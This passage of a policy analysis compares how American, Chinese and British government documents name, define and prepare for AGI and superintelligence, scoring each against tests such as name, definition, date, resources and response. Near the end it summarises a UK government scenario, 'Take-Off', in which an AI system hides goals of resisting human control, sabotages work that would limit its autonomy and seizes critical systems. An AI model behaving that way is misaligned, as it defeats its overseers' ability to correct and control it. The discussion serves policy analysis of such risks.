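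The other document is Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on 2 June. Much of it concerns ordinary cyber defence, with deadlines of 30 days for strengthening government networks and for setting up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies find and repair software flaws together. Its third section goes further and gives officials 60 days to build a scheme for the most capable models:

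1. Officials develop classified tests of how good AI models are at hacking and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model above it is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
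4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

Every step in the order that involves a developer is voluntary. Trump added a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the order seems to be a reaction to the cybersecurity risks of frontier models.

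The order uses "frontier" seven times but never uses "AGI", "superintelligence", "control" or "catastrophic". Its structure is still the best of any American document so far, with a measurable threshold, an official who decides whether a model has crossed it, and a possible next step. It fails the tests because the threshold covers only hacking and the order does not tie it to loss of control. An agency that can do this for hacking could do much the same for automated AI research, and extending the order would require changing only a few lines. The drafters would also have to give the government some power to act on what it learns, because a developer can currently choose not to ask.

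The fourth section directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. This wording presumes a human offender. In the attack on Hugging Face that alarmed Amodei, the agents had no instructions to attack, so a prosecutor would first have to identify a person to charge.

### The order that renamed artificial intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). He had begun using the phrase "super intelligence" earlier that month, and Croxton's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) described this as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the document's full text, which has four sections.

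According to Section 1, American scientists named the field seventy years ago, and today's technology far exceeds what they imagined. On this account, frontier systems now "amplify human ingenuity" and open up new forms of creativity, and so represent "a new era of Super Intelligence". The executive branch will therefore use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" as far as the law permits, and will not acknowledge the old terms "in any applicable setting". Amplifying human ingenuity does not distinguish these systems from a good search engine, and the section does not compare them with the best human minds, the comparison on which Bostrom's definition of superintelligence rests.

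Section 2 requires agencies to use the new words in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. They may leave older regulations, contracts, grants and presidential actions as they are. Statutes also keep their existing wording, because only Congress can change them.

Section 3 gives "Super Intelligence" the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code. Congress enacted that definition in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, whose history Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* sets out. The definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people, including spam filters and software that suggests films. Many offices have therefore used software for years that counts as "Super Intelligence" in federal usage.

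The same section also contains the one instruction that might eventually matter for planning, which gave the president's science adviser 60 days to send him draft legislation with a federal definition of "Super Intelligence" that reflects the capabilities described in section 1. The adviser also had to assess whether this definition should modify, expand or replace the legal definition of artificial intelligence, list the other statutes that would need changing, and recommend any further steps for the executive branch.

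Under the standard terms in Section 4, the order creates no rights enforceable in court, its implementation depends on available funds, and the White House science office pays to publish it.

The proposal was due on 28 November 2026, and no public sign of it had appeared by then. The adviser may still have met the deadline, because the order requires him to submit the text to the president but doesn't require anyone to publish it. If the drafters keep the current broad definition, "Super Intelligence" will still include spam filters. If they limit it to very capable systems and let it replace the old definition, existing laws that refer to artificial intelligence may no longer cover ordinary software. They could avoid both problems by defining "Super Intelligence" separately and leaving the old definition alone. That would give the United States a legal definition of something like superintelligence,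 provided that they wrote it in terms easier to test than the phrases in section 1.

The administration has been fairly open about the political purpose of the change. According to Hindustan Times, it is an attempt to improve public opinion of AI, which has suffered from fears about jobs and electricity prices. The newspaper cites a poll in which 71 per cent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails and 73 per cent opposed a new data centre in their community. The White House's fact sheet for the order, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), opens by presenting the order as the replacement of one term with another, although the menu above it still listed a page called "Lead the World in AI".

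### Counting words after the renaming

Trump's change of term from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" affects word searches. In June 2026, at the start of Order 14409, he declared that the United States "continues to lead the world in Artificial Intelligence". In October, announcing an interagency body called the Super Intelligence Force, he wanted to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", as Crowell & Moring quote him. Both statements make the same claim about the same technology, but a search for "super intelligence" finds only the second.

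The table gives the counts for three of the documents, including titles but leaving out the Action Plan's table of contents.

| Document | AGI | Superintelligence (one word) | "Super Intelligence" | Frontier | Control | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 | About 25 | 0 |
| Order 14409, June 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Renaming order, September 2026 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

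A researcher who runs such a search across American documents in a few years will find that the phrase "Super Intelligence" went from almost no uses to thousands in the autumn of 2026, and might conclude that the US government had suddenly begun to prepare for superintelligence. Older texts keep their original wording, which would make the jump look even more like a change of policy. Newer summaries of those texts could also mislead, since an agency describing the 2025 plan today should presumably call it a plan for "Super Intelligence". The phrase alone is therefore not enough for an American executive document written after 29 September 2026 to pass the test of name. To pass, the document would have to describe systems that far exceed people, or refer to AGI.

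The renaming could also make planning documents slightly harder to write. Officials could previously use "superintelligence" to warn about AI that far exceeds the best human minds. The order does not forbid the single word, but a memo that distinguishes it from "Super Intelligence" only by a space and two capital letters will confuse almost everybody. Officials can still write "AGI" or, more clearly, describe the capability.

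The new name may spread beyond the government. In late November Trump claimed that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what listed companies tell investors, would soon make it mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that neither the White House nor the commission immediately gave details. The commission could press companies to use the term through guidance or questions about their filings. A binding rule would probably need a formal process with an analysis of costs and benefits, and companies could challenge it in court as compelled speech. If the term did become mandatory, companies might have to apply it to ordinary software such as spam filters, and plans for actual superintelligence would become as hard to find in company filings as in government documents.

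## The wording of Chinese national and Beijing city plans

Chinese AI policy comes from several levels of government. The Communist Party's Politburo, a group of 24 senior officials, sets the direction, and state media publish short summaries of its meetings, known as readouts. The State Council, the national cabinet, issues more detailed policy, and every five years the national legislature adopts a plan for the whole economy. Cities and provinces write their own measures, which apply only locally. English-language writers often use "Beijing" for both the national government and the city, so a headline about Beijing's AGI policy may concern only the city.

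### One term with two translations

Chinese officials write *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) for general AI. *Rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence", and *tongyong* means "in general use" or "general-purpose", so the phrase can cover both AGI and general-purpose AI. According to Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, translators choose between these renderings and a third, "general artificial intelligence", depending on context.

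English versions differ even on the title of the measures for general AI that Beijing's city government issued in May 2023. The city's own translation uses "AGI" throughout, and AGORA's database entry is titled *Measures for Promoting Innovation and Development of Artificial General Intelligence in Beijing* (2023). State media wrote "general AI". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, used "General Purpose Artificial Intelligence" when it translated the Beijing municipal government's later *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote “AI+” (2024-2025)*, which cites the measures.

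Heide quotes *Economic Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, which described general AI as "an AI system with universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". Autonomy and creativity suggest something beyond a chatbot, but the newspaper did not compare the system with people, so readers could still disagree about whether a given model qualifies.

Other Chinese writers have used the term in both senses. *政治局会议有哪些值得关注？* (2023), a Zheshang Securities note to investors from April 2023, defined general AI as machines that think like people and do many kinds of work as people do, which fits AGI. It then described something closer to general-purpose software, arguing that industry needed general AI to connect devices, companies and supply chains, and recommended watching smart cars, smart homes and household appliances. A year later China Electronics News (2024) reported that AI had already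 entered the stage of general AI "represented by large models". That claim cannot refer to AI at the level of a skilled adult, though Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who counted the language models of 2023 as AGI, might accept it under either translation.

The choice of translation matters most for a sentence in Chapter 12 of the Chinese government's 15th Five-Year Plan (*中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要*), which covers 2026 to 2030. The sentence encourages innovation in multimodal AI, agents, embodied intelligence (AI that controls a robot or another body) and swarm intelligence, and ends with an instruction to explore development paths for *tongyong rengong zhineng*.

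If the term means AGI, the state has told researchers to look for a way to build something that does not yet exist. Officials would fund several unproven lines of research, and risk planners would need to know what happens if one of them works. If it means general-purpose AI, the state wants companies to improve how they develop a technology they already sell. Officials would support cheaper models and wider use, and could judge success by sales.

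The next sentence in the plan can support either reading. It calls for *tongyong* large models to develop alongside models for particular industries. *Tongyong* plainly means "general-purpose" there, so it may mean the same in the earlier sentence. But the drafters already had a phrase for general-purpose models, so the earlier sentence would add little if it referred to them too. Its words "explore" and "paths" also suit an unsolved problem better than an existing product. AGI is probably the better translation, but not by a wide margin, because the sentence does not specify "at human level".

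### The Politburo readout of April 2023

On 28 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Politburo readout included one sentence on general AI. In Heide's translation, it called for officials to attach importance to developing general AI, build an innovation ecosystem for it, and attach importance to preventing risks. Heide notes that no earlier Politburo readout had promoted general AI, and that the State Council's 2017 AI plan and later documents had rarely mentioned general systems.

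South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* presented this as a statement about AGI, which it described as a more powerful version of current technology. But the meeting was about the economy. Zheshang Securities' summary covers weak demand, government spending and a new model for the property industry, and the brokers took the sentence on general AI as a sign of where policy support would go. In that context, "general-purpose AI" is at least as plausible a translation as "AGI". Leaders who had just seen ChatGPT succeed had an obvious reason to want Chinese companies to build similar products, whatever they thought about human-level AI.

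The readout does not specify which risks officials should prevent. They could include loss of control, job losses or chatbots that give politically unacceptable answers. The readout's single sentence is not a strategy, and it would pass only the test on name, provided the term means AGI.

### Beijing city's measures for general AI

China Justice Observer's *Beijing Promotes Artificial Intelligence Development* dates the Beijing city government's measures for general AI to 23 May 2023. Officials announced them a week later at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference, according to China Daily's *Beijing to establish AI innovation hub by 2025* (2023). The measures carry out a wider plan to make the city an AI innovation hub by 2025. The municipal government's English version (2023) lists 21 measures in five groups.

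Three measures concern computing power. The city would arrange for cloud companies to supply it, build new public computing centres, and manage capacity across several providers through one platform. Heide, who describes the measures and a companion partnership plan, reports that one of the two documents calls the need for computing power "urgent". The city planned to have Alibaba's cloud subsidiary and the Beijing Supercomputing Cloud Center pool and subsidise computing, and to use capacity in neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. Heide thinks American export controls on chips had probably made the shortage worse. Both AGI developers and companies training more ordinary systems, such as translation models, would need this capacity.

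Another three measures concern data. The city would assemble Chinese-language training sets, set up data-labelling bases, and create a platform for specialists to help with detailed labelling. Heide also mentions a data partnership with nine initial members and a trading platform for high-quality data. These measures address practical problems in building large language models in 2023, and nothing in them suggests that the drafters were considering more capable systems.

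The one real exception is measure 11, one of the five measures on models. The other four cover algorithms for large models, tools for cleaning and managing data, ways to evaluate models, and the software and hardware that run them. Measure 11 commits the city to developing basic theory for AGI and looking for new routes to it, including general intelligent agents, embodied intelligence and brain-inspired intelligence. Researchers who pursue such routes typically doubt that larger language models will be enough. Measure 11 does not mention human-level performance, but "AGI" is a reasonable translation here.

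The six measures on applications use "AGI technologies" far more loosely. They would apply these technologies to government services, medicine, scientific research, finance, self-driving cars and city management. The finance measure covers risk control, investment advice and customer support, though answering customers' questions does not require AGI. The city management measure first refers to AGI technologies and then describes the use of large models, evidently treating the two as the same thing.

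The last four measures concern regulation. The city would try out light supervision in parts of the Zhongguancun technology zone, help developers complete security assessments and register their algorithms, strengthen data protection, and train researchers in codes of conduct. Heide also found that models with "social mobilisation capabilities", meaning they can sway public opinion at scale, would need a security assessment. That rule is about the government's control of public debate. The city's interest in research on "intent alignment", which aims to make a model do what people intend, is more relevant to loss of control. Heide calls such research a critical pillar of safety work at some leading AI companies.

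Nearly every measure in the city's English version would still make sense if "AGI" were replaced with "large models". The exception is Measure 11, which is about finding alternatives to large models. Five months later, the Shanghai municipal government's *上海市推动人工智能大模型创新发展若干措施（2023-2025 年）* (2023) used the Chinese term in a similar way. Its measures are for large models, and their stated purposes include creating an innovation ecosystem for general AI.

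In their English version, Beijing's measures pass the test on name but fail those on definition, date and response. They also narrowly fail the test on resources, because the computing centres and data they provide are in practice for large models, and measure 11 assigns no institute, office or money to AGI research. They would pass that test if the translation were taken literally, since "the AGI sector" would then receive the computing centres and data. The measures aim to help companies build general AI and would do little to prepare the city for its arrival.

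### The State Council's "AI Plus" opinions

National policy became more practical. In April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018, and CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) translates the readout. Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, stressed self-reliance and a strong orientation towards applications, and called for better chips and software, new laws and monitoring of risks. In the Chinese text, available in the Zhejiang Department of Transport's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调*, he also acknowledged weaknesses in basic theory and demanded breakthroughs there. Both sides of the argument over Chinese aims can therefore cite the speech.

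Four months later the State Council published the document known as the "AI Plus" opinions. In China, "opinions" of this kind are instructions to ministries and provinces. CSET's English translation is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The opinions aim to spread AI through six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. They set targets for three years:

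| Year | Target |
|---|---|
| 2027 | AI is widely integrated into the six fields, and the adoption rate of new smart devices and agents exceeds 70 per cent |
| 2030 | The adoption rate exceeds 90 per cent, and the "intelligent economy" is a major source of growth |
| 2035 | China has fully entered a new stage of intelligent economy and society |

The numbers measure how widely people use AI, not how capable it is. The State Council does not say how to calculate an adoption rate, or whether a phone with a voice assistant would count. China could meet the 2030 target with models no better than those of 2025, or miss it even if a Chinese laboratory had built AGI, if few people had access to it.

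The State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025) contains neither *tongyong rengong zhineng* nor any term for superintelligence in the Chinese original, so the translation problem does not arise. Point 7 comes nearest, supporting the exploration of several technical routes and new basic designs for models. Point 12 encourages researchers to enter AI's "uncharted territories". Either could cover research on AGI, but neither compares the resulting AI with human abilities, so the opinions do not name AGI even if obvious synonyms count. The targets are not forecasts of AGI, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning ministry that coordinates the programme, has no task related to AGI.

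Point 14, on safety, calls for a system of monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which could form the basis of a response to AGI. The risks it lists are problems with existing products: models whose workings nobody can inspect, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and discrimination by algorithms. The State Council does not describe an event that would start an emergency response or tie the system to loss of control, so point 14 fails the test on response. The US AI Action Plan, published a month earlier, fails it for much the same reason.

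In CSET's translation of the passage on employment, officials should strengthen "the application of AI in employment risk assessment", which implies that AI would do the assessing. The Chinese more naturally means that officials should assess the risks that AI applications pose to jobs, and the end of the sentence, about reducing the impact on employment, supports this reading. If so, the State Council appears more worried about automation than the English suggests, though it still does not consider an economy in which AI can do most jobs.

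### The 15th Five-Year Plan

The national legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan on 12 March 2026, and the government published it the next day. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) calls it China's overarching blueprint and notes its promise of "extraordinary measures" in AI and other advanced technologies. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments from Stanford University, Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the previous one. Paul Triolo, also in the collection, calls AI the organising logic of a broad industrial transformation.

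General AI is a very small part of the plan. In the running text of the chapters on industry, science and digital policy, the term occurs only in the sentence about development paths. Chapter 5 lists the industries of the future that the state hopes will drive growth, including quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and embodied intelligence, but it does not list general AI. Chapter 13 makes the "AI Plus" programme part of the national plan and sets the aim of leading in AI's industrial applications. The plan gives a figure for fine particles in city air and requires spending on research and development to grow by more than 7 per cent a year, but it sets no milestone for general AI.

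Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), published a week before the plan was adopted, calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. Whether that is correct depends on the translation, because the State Council's 2017 plan had already used the phrase "data-driven general artificial intelligence", as quoted in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*. Trivium's claim is correct only if the Chinese term did not mean AGI in 2017 and does now. ChatGPT may have changed what officials understood by the term, but the use of the same term in both plans is poor evidence that its meaning changed.

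Commentators also disagree about how much a mention of AGI matters. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that the plan gives AGI less than half a sentence in 140 pages, which it says suggests that the drafters did not understand the subject. A commenter replies that priorities in a five-year plan usually feed into the criteria for promoting provincial leaders, so even a short phrase can direct state resources. If so, the effect would probably be weak here, because a governor can count factories that use AI far more easily than measure progress in exploring a path to AGI.

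The plan meets the naming criterion if the term means AGI, which is the more likely meaning. It does not define the term or estimate when general AI might arrive. However, Chapter 8 directs officials to organise forecasts of frontier technologies and keep a list of critical ones, and this work could produce a government estimate of AGI's arrival. The plan fails the resources criterion because it assigns no office or money to general AI, although it promises large amounts of computing power and research support for AI as a whole.

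The plan also lacks an adequate way to respond to AI risks, although it includes several of the parts needed. Chapter 14 calls for managing the risks of AI systems throughout their life through monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and chapter 12 calls for a system to assess what models can do. Chapter 5 endorses "trigger-based regulation" for emerging industries but specifies no triggers. In the DigiChina collection, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang explains that the term means letting innovation proceed and intervening quickly once concrete risks appear. Waiting for visible harm can work for delivery drones, since a few accidents will show what needs fixing, but it is a poor method for AI that might already be beyond human control when the harm appears. Officials could choose a capability level that requires action and use the proposed assessments to detect when a model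 reaches it.

| Document | Level | Name | Definition | Date | Resources | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures for general AI, May 2023 | City | Pass, in the city's English version | Fail | Fail | Narrow fail | Fail |
| "AI Plus" opinions, August 2025 | National | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | National | Pass, if the term means AGI | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

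China also has safety frameworks and emergency plans outside these documents.

### The dispute over a Chinese race to AGI

In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China that China does not appear to be racing towards AGI, although American politicians and companies often justify speed by the danger that China will build it first. They reported, without naming individuals, that most influential Chinese policy advisers were unconvinced that AGI was imminent and saw current methods as a promising step towards it but probably not enough. They added that China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority or target, and that it was unclear whether the leaders considered it desirable. The leaders mainly wanted AI to help the economy move away from cheap exports, and there was no sign of a huge state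 project like the Manhattan Project.

The Jamestown Foundation's opposing article, published that October, argues that the Chinese government does not have to choose between spreading AI and building AGI, because it is combining them in a single state-directed project. The article traces this ambition to the 2017 plan and argues that official talk of "frontier" AI has always included AGI. Researchers at CSET also argue that state-backed institutes are pursuing AGI by routes other than ever-larger language models, and that an observer who looks only for enormous American-style training runs could miss the Chinese effort.

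Both sides can cite the "AI Plus" opinions. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke treat the programme as proof that the government has strengthened its commitment to adoption, and its headline targets fit that reading well. But CSET writes in the note above its translation that the State Council also "advocates for research and innovation in various AI paths", and an institute that hoped to reach AGI through robots or brain science could apply for support under that heading. Beijing's measure 11 is better evidence for CSET's argument because it names such routes and connects them to general AI, but it is city policy. Heide describes the city as leading the implementation of a national shift, which gives the measure some weight as evidence of national policy. However, Beijing is home to many of the country's leading AI companies and institutes and would have reason to support their research in any case.

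The Five-Year Plan appeared after both articles and slightly supports the Jamestown side. Several technologies it names just before general AI, such as agents and embodied intelligence, are also routes in measure 11, so national planners may now have adopted a previously local idea. Johanna Costigan, another DigiChina contributor, calls the official signals on AGI "tellingly sparse" but considers it equally telling that they exist. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's main claim still holds, because an instruction to explore is not a target. The plan's competitive language is about science and technology as a whole or, where it is specific to AI, about industrial applications. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, also expected planners to prioritize self-reliance, robots and wide adoption.

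On present evidence, the Chinese state supports some research towards AGI but has not made AGI a national goal. "Racing" is too strong a word for the published plans, though it may suit companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose leaders openly aim for AGI or superintelligence. Even if the government wanted only useful products, one of these companies could still build AGI.

Budgets would be better evidence of what leaders want than further study of the wording. If they mainly want adoption, most money should go to subsidies for users, cheap computing for small firms and models for particular industries. If they want AGI, some institutes should receive large grants for many years without having to produce anything to sell. The Five-Year Plan also calls for studying the case for very large computing clusters. Reserving one for a few teams working on general AI, instead of renting it out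 to thousands of companies, would suggest that the government wants AGI. Detailed plans based on the sentence about development paths could also settle the translation if they defined general AI by comparison with people or set a milestone for it.

China's shortage of advanced chips makes these plans harder to interpret. In the DigiChina collection, Kendra Schaefer reads the new plan as an attempt to get more out of the hardware China already has, under pressure from American export controls. A government that wanted AGI but lacked chips would pool its computing power, favour research that needs less of it, and promote applications in the meantime, but a government with little interest in AGI might do much the same. China's aims should become clearer if it obtains enough advanced chips to choose between a giant training run and cheaper services for its factories, unless the training run takes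 place in secret.

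## The wording of United Kingdom plans

British ministers wrote about AGI in a national strategy in September 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Officials have since written about it at much greater length, but the most detailed papers carry a notice that they are not government policy.

### The 2021 baseline

The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) aims to make Britain a "global AI superpower". Most of it concerns skills, data, computing power and business use of AI. Near the end, it says the government takes seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unforeseeable changes it would bring to Britain and the world.

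Ministers explained their reasoning in an earlier passage. They recalled that since the 1950s the promised breakthroughs in AI had always been "about 20 years away", and admitted that AGI might seem like science fiction. They nevertheless took "the firm stance" that the government should watch the technology, treat AGI as a real possibility and steer development in a peaceful direction. They added that AI could change the world long before any system "wakes up". That phrase is unfortunate because AGI is defined by what a system can do, so a minister who waited for a machine to become conscious could miss it.

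The government planned three actions. Within six months, it would set up horizon scanning, a standing watch for new developments, to improve its awareness of AI safety. The Office for AI, the team then in charge of AI policy, would coordinate a cross-department assessment of long-term risks and check whether the government had enough technical expertise. Officials would work with the armed forces, the security services and leading researchers on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophes.

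The 2021 strategy passes the test on name and barely passes on resources, because it gives the Office for AI a task, but no money for it, in a passage that begins with non-aligned AGI. It fails on definition and date, and also on response, because it contains no instructions for an official who concluded that AGI was a year away. The American Action Plan and China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which came several years later, each pass on fewer criteria.

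### Frontier AI and the Bletchley summit

Officials began to prefer the term "frontier AI" in 2023, when Rishi Sunak's government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) used it in a paper for the summit. The term lets officials avoid arguing about human-level AI, because anyone can list today's leading models. But it doesn't define when AI has reached human level, and the models it covers change every time a company releases something better.

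The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit, covers loss of control more directly. The forum post *UK Government publishes "Frontier AI: capabilities and risks" Discussion Paper* reproduces the main passages. *Frontier AI* reports that many experts considered loss of control a real possibility that could be permanent and catastrophic, while others doubted that sufficiently capable AI agents would ever exist. Such agents might surpass human experts at political strategy, weapons design or improving themselves, but they could cause a catastrophe only if they also had some control over important systems, such as military or financial ones. The paper calls the risk "hypothetical and hotly disputed". Its reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, who has often warned about loss of control, and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic, which may help to explain the paper's balance.

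The condition about control over important systems would make a good trigger because a government can check it far more easily than whether a model has reached AGI. Officials could keep a register of the payment, power and weapons systems that AI can operate without a person's approval, and ministers could agree in advance what to do when officials added a new kind of system. But the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) states on its page for the paper, *Frontier AI*, that the paper does not represent government policy, and no department had to act on it.

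The Bletchley Declaration had more political weight because the countries at the summit, including the United States and China, agreed to it. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) describes it as a joint agreement to work towards the safe development of frontier AI. The signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, including through unintended problems of control, but they did not mention AGI or commit to any particular action if a model proved uncontrollable. One roundtable at the summit was about loss of control. UK government summaries of the discussions also record the warning that nobody can withdraw an openly released model once it turns out to be dangerous. Any plan for AGI that relies on recalling or suspending a model would fail if the model had been openly released.

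### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

Labour won the general election of July 2024, and within days the new ministers commissioned a plan from Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who had helped to organise the Bletchley summit. DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) contains 50 recommendations. The government replied on the day it was published in January 2025, agreeing to 47 in full and two in part. It had already begun a consultation on copyright, the subject of the remaining recommendation. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, saw a change of tone from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth".

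DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025) restates every recommendation Clifford made, so a search of it covers those too. It contains neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence". "Frontier" appears four times, always in connection with AI companies or Britain's stake in the industry. In his foreword, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, writes that AI is "not a technology that is coming" but one that is already here. That is a fair argument for using today's tools in hospitals and schools, but it also directs attention away from future AI, which his predecessors had promised to monitor.

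Clifford writes that nobody can be certain what AI will look like in a decade, but that experts on balance expect rapid progress to continue. He therefore recommends an "asymmetric bet". Britain will benefit from current AI and from better infrastructure and skills even if progress slows, and if it continues, being the home of advanced AI could give the country a say in decisions that others would otherwise make. He weighs the risk of being left out, but does not consider here AI that is dangerous wherever it is built. His reasoning would apply to that danger too, because he judges preparing too little to be much riskier than preparing too much, and an AGI contingency plan would cost far less than a supercomputer.

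### Recommendations that would matter if AGI arrived

Six of the recommendations concern computing power. The best known would expand the AI Research Resource, which includes publicly funded supercomputers at Bristol and Cambridge, at least twentyfold by 2030. Clifford expects each pound spent on AI chips in 2030 to buy eight times as much computing as it does now, so the chips for a twentyfold expansion would cost about two and a half times as much as today's.

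Clifford assumes in a footnote that AI's computing requirements will grow fourfold each year, or roughly a thousandfold over five years. If the leading models' requirements grow at that rate, a resource 20 times larger would be about one-fiftieth as large relative to them as it is now. He writes that Britain must "run to stand still", but on these numbers it would be falling behind. The expanded resource could support university research and safety testing, but it would be unlikely to let the state build AGI itself.

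Publicly controlled computing could still help in an emergency. Clifford wants enough of it to keep critical services running if the market is disrupted, and he recommends programme directors who can allocate capacity quickly and independently. They could move computers from research projects to testing a suspect model or defending government networks. The government accepted the recommendation but promised only to plan how to allocate computing to its missions, which are broad aims such as economic growth. Clifford also proposes working with the intelligence agencies on the security of AI infrastructure. This would be more important with AGI than with current models, because a thief who copied the model would need only computers to run it.

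Recommendation 50 calls for a unit to maximise Britain's stake in frontier AI, partly by supporting national champions and connecting them with the national security community. If one of these companies approached AGI, officials would already have contacts there. Clifford hopes that such companies will also give Britain influence over the "values, safety and governance" of future AI. The government cites global leadership, economic security and benefits for citizens as reasons in its reply. The plan creates a potential conflict of interest, since a government that has spent years promoting a company may be slow to order it to stop.

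The recommendations on safety research come closest to preparing for AGI. Clifford asks the government to maintain and expand the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, and its research on model testing, the foundations of safety and society's resilience. DSIT agreed, and promised to consult on a law against "the critical risks associated with the next generation of the most powerful AI models". It also intended to put the institute in statute, which would make it harder for a later minister to close. Another recommendation is to expand the institute's grants for outside research. DSIT did not explain which risks were critical, or what the institute could do if a model failed its tests.

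Recommendation 32 shows how much the emphasis had changed. In 2021 the government wanted horizon scanning to improve its awareness of AI safety. In 2025 it agreed to build a horizon-scanning team that would follow AI's capabilities to find uses for them in public services, and perhaps share those uses with businesses. This team might well be the first in government to notice a model approaching AGI, but its instructions would be to look for somewhere to deploy the model.

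The government's response fails all five tests. "The next generation of the most powerful AI models" is not a synonym for AGI, because every generation has its most powerful models, and the document gives no definition or date. It narrowly fails the resources test, as the American plan did. The institute is a real office, but the document does not connect its funding to loss of control, automated AI research or human-level AI. The proposed law might have counted as a response, but the document promises only to consult, which does not tell anyone what to do.

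### Five scenarios for 2030

Meanwhile, GO-Science had been working on a method for planning without a forecast. More than 70 experts helped build its first scenarios in 2023. They began with five critical uncertainties, meaning important factors that could go either way: AI's capability, access to it, its safety, how widely people use it, and geopolitics. Each had two extreme outcomes, giving 32 possible combinations. GO-Science removed the inconsistent ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. GO-Science published the results in April 2025 as the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*.

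GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced the earlier scenarios in June 2026. Officials from the AI Security Institute and DSIT helped write it, and 13 government bodies, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence, took part in workshops. The new version treats job loss as a separate, sixth uncertainty and scores each of the six from 1 to 5. A high score for security means AI does what its operators intend and stays under their control.

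| Scenario | AI by 2030 compared with people | Capability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better at a minority of cognitive tasks | 1 | 4 |
| Open Frontier | Better at a minority of cognitive tasks | 1 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to an average person at most cognitive tasks | 3 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Equal to an average person at most cognitive tasks | 3 | 4 |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 5 | 1 |

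GO-Science gives two definitions of AGI, and the number of scenarios that include AGI depends on which is used. In the glossary, it defines AGI as human-level or better performance across most cognitive tasks, which would cover the last three scenarios. In an annex, it attributes to Morris and colleagues a definition that requires a system to perform any cognitive task a person can, which only Take-Off comes close to meeting. The glossary definition is closer to the DeepMind ladder, which requires most tasks rather than all. Shane Legg, one of the researchers who devised the ladder, was among the outside experts who reviewed or advised on the scenarios.

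Take-Off is unusually frank for a government publication. In it, automated AI research produces a rapid series of better systems from 2029. The leading American companies merge into a partnership with their government, which controls access to the best models. Britain and other close intelligence allies receive limited access several months later, and the public waits several months more. During training, the leading system has acquired goals that include resisting human control, which it hides from its operators. It sabotages work that might limit its autonomy, and gains control of critical systems because the race with China makes everyone reluctant to slow down. People still approve its most important decisions but rarely understand them. GO-Science writes that, in the most extreme case, the outcome could be an existential threat.

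This scenario exposes a weakness in the Action Plan's approach to sovereignty. Britain could own all the computers it wanted and still have no model to run on them that matched the leading one, because the Americans would control that model and developers would no longer release their best systems openly. Early access for safety testing, agreed before the race became so tense, might help Britain more than extra chips.

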